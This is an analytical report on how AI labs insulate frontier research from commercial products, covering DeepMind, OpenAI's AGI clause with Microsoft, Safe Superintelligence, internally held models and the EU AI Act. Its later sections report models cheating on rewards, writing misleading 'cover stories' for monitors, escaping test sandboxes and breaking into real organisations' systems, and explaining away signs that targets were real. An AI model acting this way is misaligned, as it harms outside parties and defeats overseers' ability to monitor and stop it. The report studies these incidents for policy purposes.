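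In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive role. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He would be responsible for both frontier research and products, including the development of Gemini and the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis wrote proudly that the laboratory had become "the AI engine room of Google".

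Staff and management disagreed about how much this mattered. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, thought losing a chief executive without a replacement meant Google was absorbing part of the laboratory. One called it a "small step" in a trend that had gone on for some time. In a newsletter a few days later, Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, wrote that engineers feared the collapse of a longstanding "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent.

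A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London. Peers also played down the change in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, saying Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

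Peers is probably right that the announcement changed little about daily work. That doesn't contradict the engineers' complaint, because a laboratory can lose its independence gradually over several years. Google's denial is harder to assess because "research autonomy" can mean several things. For example, researchers may be free to choose their experiments while someone else decides which models to release, to whom and when.

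Google made one of those decisions in April 2026, when it signed an agreement that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and named the agreement as the trigger. DeepMind's researchers could object to the agreement but had no power to stop it. Under the 2015 plan, they might at least have been able to take the question to three independent board members.

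Commercial pressure on the laboratory was also growing. Google had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and its best available model trailed those of several competitors. One engineer told Nolan that when something underperforms, Google usually responds with a big reorganisation that moves computing power and changes priorities. A firm that is behind its competitors has good business reasons to put research and products under the same manager, so efforts to insulate safety decisions from sales are likely to meet the strongest resistance then.

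### Explanations for the failure

The most natural explanation is that DeepMind's work was too valuable for Google to let go. That would also explain why Alphabet gave Isomorphic Labs and Waymo independent structures but put DeepMind's general models at the centre of the group. The August 2026 announcement fits too. Two of Google's most senior engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, were leaving to start an independent public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit) for research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google agreed to be a founding investor, so it was willing to fund outside AI research as long as Gemini stayed inside the company.

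But commercial value cannot fully explain why the plan failed, because Google already considered AI central to its products when it reached terms in 2018. ChatGPT did not end the talks either, since it appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after Alphabet had called them off. It helps explain the merger with Google Brain and the pressure that followed. Something else must explain why Alphabet had abandoned by 2021 an agreement that both sides could accept in 2018.

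The plan may have failed because of the people involved and the timing. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had run Alphabet since 2015, handed over to Pichai in December 2019, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, left the laboratory the same year. With other people in charge, or a faster negotiation, the two sides might have signed a binding agreement before the models became so useful. This explanation is plausible but almost impossible to test, because there was only one negotiation.

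It would also be a discouraging explanation for anyone hoping that companies will separate research from products voluntarily. DeepMind had famous researchers, a sympathetic owner at the start and a written agreement from before the sale. If those advantages were not enough without the right executives in the right year, few laboratories are likely to do better. Laboratories' main bargaining power is that their staff can leave. Several of DeepMind's best-known researchers left in 2026, but they joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell AI products.

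By the end of Mallaby's excerpt, Hassabis has come to a different conclusion, that governance structures are the wrong tool for making AI safe. His opinion deserves attention because he spent years trying to build such a structure and knows the obstacles better than most. But he had also become a senior executive of the company that refused it, which gave him an obvious reason to decide that the refusal did not matter much.

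The history does not really test his view. No board with three independent members ever ran DeepMind, so nobody found out whether such a board would have delayed an unsafe model or simply approved whatever Google wanted. The plan failed because DeepMind could not get its owner's consent. A law would not need that consent, although Google would no doubt make the same argument to legislators that it made to DeepMind.

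Hassabis still supports outside oversight, and in 2026 he proposed a standards body. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it much better than nothing but notes that it would be at least partly voluntary and would cover only models intended for release. Laboratories would initially share their models up to 30 days before release. Inspection at that stage could catch some dangerous products, but a board inside the laboratory could, in principle, have objected before training began and dealt with models that the company used internally and never sold.

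Even if Google had honoured the 2018 terms, they would have left a large gap, because they covered DeepMind but not Google Brain, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. After a separation, Google would have had strong reason to expand Brain and could have trained frontier models there with no independent directors. A rule separating frontier research from products would have to cover that research anywhere in the group, not just in the laboratory that had asked to leave.

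## OpenAI's contract clause on AGI, and a company without products

While DeepMind was still asking Google for independence, OpenAI signed a contract with a clause that let Microsoft commercialise its technology only until OpenAI built AGI. Over almost seven years, the companies redefined AGI and changed who would decide when it had been built, then apparently dropped the clause in April 2026 without ever applying it. Safe Superintelligence, started in 2024 by an OpenAI co-founder, took a simpler approach and said it would sell nothing until it had reached its goal.

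### The licence of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but by 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited each investor's return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on an investment of $10 million, and the nonprofit would get anything above the cap. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

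OpenAI had about 100 employees and said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". When Microsoft invested that July, OpenAI's announcement said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It would instead license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison, 2026). Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had no obligation to license any given technology and would refuse if licensing it went against the mission.

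OpenAI's plan to leave products to Microsoft resembled the technology licence that Google's chief executive had proposed to DeepMind in 2017. The plan did not last, because OpenAI became a product company itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had not foreseen this change or how much money it would need, and that it would have chosen another structure if it had.

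The AGI exclusion stayed in the contract, however. OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI. It also said that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2023).

The exclusion was a form of commercial insulation, meant to let the nonprofit's board decide what to do with AGI without its largest commercial partner already holding the rights. But the published terms restricted only Microsoft, so OpenAI could still have sold AGI or used it internally. The terms also did nothing for containment. A model could be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems long before it was AGI, and Microsoft's licence would have covered it.

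### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a mission statement, but a contract needs to specify how to measure "most". Suppose office work makes up 45 per cent of jobs and 55 per cent of pay, and an AI system outperforms people at all office work but no physical work. The system would count as AGI if "most" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of jobs. The charter also leaves open whether the system must be cheaper than people, and whether it must have done the work or only be capable of it.

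In 2023, the two companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, in a report Willison quotes, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

A profit test is easier to measure but largely defeats the purpose of the exclusion. The 2019 terms were meant to keep AGI out of investors' hands, but under the reported test a system could not count as AGI until it was capable of earning enough to pay the earliest investors in full. A system that was superb at placing advertisements might qualify, while one that could design dangerous viruses might not, because it would have few lawful customers. The test also required a forecast, because years could pass between a system becoming capable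 of earning $100 billion and actually earning it.

The definition of AGI mattered because OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests in it. Declaring AGI early would have freed OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would have lost access to the best models just as they became most valuable. OpenAI's own board would make the decision, an arrangement the technology writer Siegler called a huge conflict of interest. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the companies were discussing terms that would let Microsoft keep using the technology after AGI.

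### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit company and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. For the first time, those rights covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

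| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ends at AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Apply only to technology short of AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
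| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not allowed until 2030 | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | No announced change |

The 2025 agreement therefore ended the original separation, even though it still used the term AGI. Microsoft could now use AGI in its products, and the panel's decision mostly affected money and exclusivity. Microsoft reportedly received about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, an arrangement that a verified declaration of AGI would have ended.

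An independent panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but it did not resolve the disagreement about what AGI meant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement. He and OpenAI's chief scientist said they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came.

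The companies set one limit as a number so that they could check it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI had been declared, its models could not exceed a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI said only that this threshold was significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of 2025.

The agreement also included something close to a boundary between research and products. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which included models intended only for research or internal deployment, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. On the published terms, OpenAI could then keep its best model from Microsoft by deciding not to sell it. For example, if OpenAI trained a powerful model in 2031 and used it only to help with its own research, Microsoft would have no right to it. If OpenAI then distilled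 a weaker model from it and sold that, Microsoft would have rights to the weaker model.

This line depends on what OpenAI intends a model for, so a developer could get around it by relabelling a model's purpose, as JPMorgan did when it called its bets hedges. The line also gives a developer a reason to keep its most capable models in-house, where outsiders know least about them.

In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but did not give the definition. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder and the advisory firm Directions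 on Microsoft (2026) also reported this. They are almost certainly right, because neither the payments nor the licence now depends on a declaration of AGI.

The companies' reasons for dropping the AGI clause are less clear. They may have wanted to avoid a dispute worth billions of dollars over a word that neither could define. A more immediate problem was Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with computing power. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal. The April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and in return Microsoft got payments it could count on. The companies may simply have dropped the AGI clause as part of that bargain.

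The companies replaced a trigger based on AGI with fixed dates, which are much easier to enforce but have no connection to what the models can do. Companies could not renegotiate a statute in this way, so a statutory boundary based on AGI would last longer than the contractual one. But every developer would still have a financial interest in how AGI was defined, much as American banks did in the meaning of "engaged principally", and a regulator or court would have to settle the definition while the technology was changing.

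### Whether the nonprofit still constrains OpenAI

The fight over OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that such structures do not always give way when enough money is at stake, although the history of the clause could suggest that they do. In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit's control over the company. Investors in two funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not do this by certain deadlines. Yet in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan for a full conversion after pressure from regulators and critics, as Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) recounts.

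The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept substantial legal powers over the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which is now a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. A safety and security committee of the Foundation oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, and its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.

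But most of the directors who would use these powers also sit on the board they would have to overrule. Of the eleven Foundation directors OpenAI lists, all except Kolter are also on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring, one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Independent oversight needs some separation between the two boards, though OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which is a reasonable aim for running a business.

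The Foundation also has more at stake in the company's share price. The reorganisation removed the caps on profits and gave the Foundation ordinary shares, a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion at the time. If a delay for safety reasons cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion on paper. The old nonprofit also had a financial interest, since it would have received all profits above the caps, but those profits were distant, while the Foundation's shares change in value whenever the company's prospects change.

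The nonprofit's legal control of OpenAI had already failed once. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, after investors and most of the staff sided with him. The board had the authority to remove him but could not keep the company together without him. The contrast with 2025 suggests that OpenAI's structure constrained it most when someone outside the company could enforce it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI over the restructuring, and they did not depend on its staff or investors. Microsoft's licence had no such outside enforcer, so the two companies could change it whenever both agreed.

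### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who tried to remove Altman. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product", and that its business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. Sutskever said at the launch that the company would not build products before achieving superintelligence, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

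SSI does not need a contract to define superintelligence because it has no licensee, so it avoided OpenAI's problem. It still needed money. Fortune (2024) quoted its claim that its team, investors and business model were "all aligned", which left unclear how the investors would earn a return.

Investors backed Safe Superintelligence (SSI) anyway. Peers's *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* described a three-month-old company with ten staff and no product raising $1 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reported that SSI then raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion. That would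 bring the total raised to roughly $8 billion for a company with about 50 employees, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites just over $7 billion.

In little more than two years, SSI raised about half of what Google agreed in 2018 to give DeepMind over ten years. This is evidence that a laboratory can pay for ambitious research without selling anything. It does not show that most laboratories could do the same, because few have a founder as famous as Sutskever. Nobody knows whether SSI can keep raising money without results.

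SSI also used its independence in 2025, when Sutskever refused Meta's attempt to buy the company, as Ashcroft reported in *Ilya Sutskever snubbed Meta takeover and takes helm at Safe Superintelligence*. Gross, then the chief executive, left for a job at Meta, and Sutskever replaced him.

SSI had no customers, but it still had investors. The Information argued that they should regard their money as a donation, and noted that venture capital firms invest on behalf of clients such as public pension funds, which expect a profit. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The newspaper gave this as an estimate and named no sources, so the pressure is plausible but unproven.

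SSI's dependence on Nvidia is easier to establish. Nvidia said it invested after gaining rare access to SSI's secret research. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the deal to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year, and that Sutskever called the choice of Nvidia's newest chips a "big bet". Globes thought Nvidia would probably recoup its investment through SSI's purchases of its processors. If so, Nvidia has an interest in SSI training larger models, though it may not care whether SSI has customers.

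Sutskever's view of products has also changed. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed," he said in a remark collected in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*. One safety argument for deployment is that developers learn about faults when many people use a model. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that the company would launch its first language model within days. No model appeared, and there was no news of a launch in the autumn. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, written after the rumour had faded, gave an 8 per cent chance that SSI would show anything in 2026.

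SSI had kept to its plan for more than two years, which is some evidence that a separately owned laboratory can resist pressure to release products. But the plan is a statement of intent, and SSI's founders can change it. OpenAI made a similar statement in 2019 and launched ChatGPT three years later.

SSI's record provides even less evidence about containment. Having no customers limits who can misuse a model, but it does not stop thieves from copying the weights or a model from misbehaving on the company's own computers. SSI plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it has published no model or paper that would let outsiders judge whether it is succeeding.

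## AI models kept for internal use in 2026

Safe Superintelligence has never had a product. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI on a huge scale, but by late 2026 they too were keeping their strongest models to themselves. Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November) that these models were far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Each company had separated research from products within a single business and kept its most capable models on the research side.

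### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, partly explains this. A more capable model also gets better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety guardrails. Developers used to catch such behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their reasoning or write a "cover story" that misleads the people monitoring them.

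Some staff thought the companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Another option was to sell narrower products for business, science or mathematics, so that customers could benefit from a model without general access to it. Other staff doubted that the control problem had a solution and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI has already done something like the narrow option in mathematics, where an unreleased model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Outsiders received the proofs but not the model. This works well because a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. A business that wants an AI agent to work in its own computer systems needs much more access to the model and has no equally reliable way to check the results.

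An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply has little bearing on models that OpenAI uses but does not release. Anthropic's spokesperson did address such models and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

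The sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no test results to check their account against. Worried employees may also be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the account in its reported reply. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so there is public evidence of how capable the models are. Events in the summer had also shown that developers could fail to contain weaker models.

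### Break-ins during testing

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' real computer systems. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's commentary for the security company Sophos, describes how an OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

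OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems during runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

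Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers re-ran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

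Another of the four models was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the researchers' re-runs. Anthropic found no attempt in any of the incidents to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

#### The boundary that failed

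The test environment for the first three incidents belonged to Irregular, a separate company working under contract with Anthropic, so a legal boundary already existed. The mistake still happened there, and the January incident went unnoticed for months. Putting Anthropic's research and products in different subsidiaries would not have closed the open connection at Irregular.

A working technical boundary would have mattered much more. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. McKerchar sees the OpenAI case as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and argues that long-established security basics still determine the outcome.

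However, isolating a model is not always possible or sufficient. OpenAI's agent escaped an environment meant to contain it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the earlier ones, in which the access was accidental. Testers may have to give a model internet access to learn how it behaves online, so they also need to monitor it and be able to stop it.

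Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for all these tests, which is normal because filters can hide what a model can do. The company later found that the filters on its public product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A law that applied only to products would therefore have missed the research tests, which were the more dangerous setting.

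The law could still help by requiring technical protections and prompt reporting. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A statute could make such measures compulsory without reorganising any company, but it would also need to require tests of whether they work. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

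### How developers use their own models

A company can make heavy use of a model it has not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell, so a developer can hold back a model for reasons other than danger.

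The disclosure came in a risk report covering the period to mid-July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the new code in the software Anthropic runs, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined that question at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its work. METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

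On the simplest reading of those figures, an improvement that used to take Anthropic 12 months now takes 6. Without the speedup from AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and the same improvement would take 10 months.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Well-defined tasks are also easier to score than most real work. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

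These uses would complicate a split before internal deployment, where only the research entity could use an unreleased model. If such a model helps to write a product's software, the product entity's engineers would have to return to a released model or accept code from the research entity. Somebody would then need to check that code for faults that a misbehaving model had introduced. The product entity could also get much of the unreleased model's benefit through distillation, if the company trained a later product on data that the model had generated.

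In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour was less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use. This is plausible because a model used inside a laboratory may have access to the company's code, computers and next generation of models. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate misuse by people, where the number of customers matters a great deal.

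In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in the models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its reviewers thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

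### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's best-known models are hard to classify as either research or products. In April 2026, the company began giving strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had first considered the model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. In June, it sold an updated model in two versions.

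Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how the two models differ. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, which happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and at first it went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By that summer Anthropic had used the model in at least four ways.

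| Use of the model | Who used it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sold as Fable 5 | The general public | Safeguards that sent some queries to a weaker model |
| Sold as Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Safeguards lifted in some areas |
| Cybersecurity tests | Anthropic and outside testers | No cybersecurity safeguards, and isolation that failed in one test |
| Anthropic's own work | Staff and automated agents | Monitoring, sandboxes and some automatic blocking |

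Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one model. Everyone can use Fable, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

If a ring-fence divided Anthropic today, both entities could need the same weights. Sharing them would suit customer protection but would be poor containment, because a thief who copied the weights from the product entity would also have the research entity's model, without the filters Anthropic runs around it. The product entity would therefore need security as strict as the research entity's.

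Anthropic can also change what a version does without selling a different model. In August it reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they had stopped too many harmless requests. It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change may well have been sensible, but it shows how hard it would be to write the boundary into law. A law that classified models by their weights would put Fable and Mythos on the same side, while one that classified them by their safeguards would let a developer move a model across the boundary by adjusting a filter.

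The term "internal" is also imprecise. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are neither customers nor ordinary employees, so a law on internal deployment would have to specify which safeguards apply to them.

### The arguments over holding models back

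The best argument for holding a model back is that fewer people can misuse it. Anyone who opens an account can try to misuse a public model, while an internal one is exposed mainly to staff, contractors and anyone who steals it. Delay can also give people time to prepare. In the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, organisations with early access used Anthropic's model to find and fix weaknesses in critically important software. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August for slowing the release of its Astra model, saying it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities.

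Developers can also use the time to improve the model. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did in the incidents. When the company later recreated that kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. But 30 per cent is a high rate, and a developer that waits for a better version may keep using the worse one internally.

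The most serious objection to keeping models internal is that outsiders learn less about them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's regular tests in November, which covered public models. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study unreleased models, and even then it did not get unrestricted access. It could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

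Anthropic's reason for withholding the details was that they could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but secrecy can leave readers with the wrong impression. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared what Anthropic told the public with what METR saw. The public version of the August risk report put the acceleration in research below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

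Some outside scrutiny is possible without a release. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. But the agreement was voluntary, and the company could choose the terms. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) discusses a body like the one Hassabis proposed, which would test models before release. Such a body would not have examined Model 2, which was kept for internal use, though some laws have begun to cover such use.

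Holding models back could also concentrate capability in a few firms. If an internal model doubles one developer's pace while its rivals continue at the old pace, that developer's lead grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. An analyst who uses the name ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it kept working internally while other leading companies slowed down. That prediction is speculative, particularly since OpenAI also has powerful unreleased models. But smaller laboratories would fall behind both companies if they had to work with older public models. Narrow products would not help them much, because a laboratory cannot train a competing general model with a service that only proves theorems.

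Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The main attraction of insulating research from commercial pressure is that a research entity with no sales targets might find it easier to delay a launch. But the entity would still want to use each new model in its own research as soon as possible, because much of its speed would depend on AI assistance. Directors who could veto a product launch but not internal use would have had no say over Model 2.

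## Laws that treat AI research and AI release differently

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a company to separate its research from its products. But several impose different duties before and after a model is released, so legislators have already had to decide what counts as research and how to treat models that a company uses but doesn't sell.

### The European Union's AI Act

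The EU's AI Act of 2024 works largely like product-safety law, with most duties beginning when a company launches an AI system or model. Article 2 sets out which launches count. One is "placing on the market" an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, which means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. Another is "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union".

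Under the Act, Gemini is a general-purpose model, while a chatbot or coding agent built on it is a system. A company's own use of its AI triggers the Act's rules only for systems.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its launch. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer creates and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second exemption can last for a model's whole life, but it is narrow. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in *AI Act Documents*, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research.

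Neither exemption mentions internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) says it is an open question whether the Act covers it. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argues that the Act starts to apply when a company begins using a system for its own work, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. On his reading, the Act would not cover pretraining or post-training, but it would cover a coding agent that engineers in Paris used on their company's software. Coverage would be harder to establish if only engineers in San Francisco used the agent, although the Act also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the Union.

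This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, as Apollo Research acknowledges, because the Act refers only to placing them on the market. That is a serious gap, since the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, applies to models, not systems. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only drafted office memos would meet these conditions, but one that wrote most of the code for a commercial chatbot might not.

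Official guidance partly covers development. The European Commission has accepted that some duties for general-purpose models relate to the development stage, according to a legal briefing on Lexis+. Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also report how they have used the model, including to develop other models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

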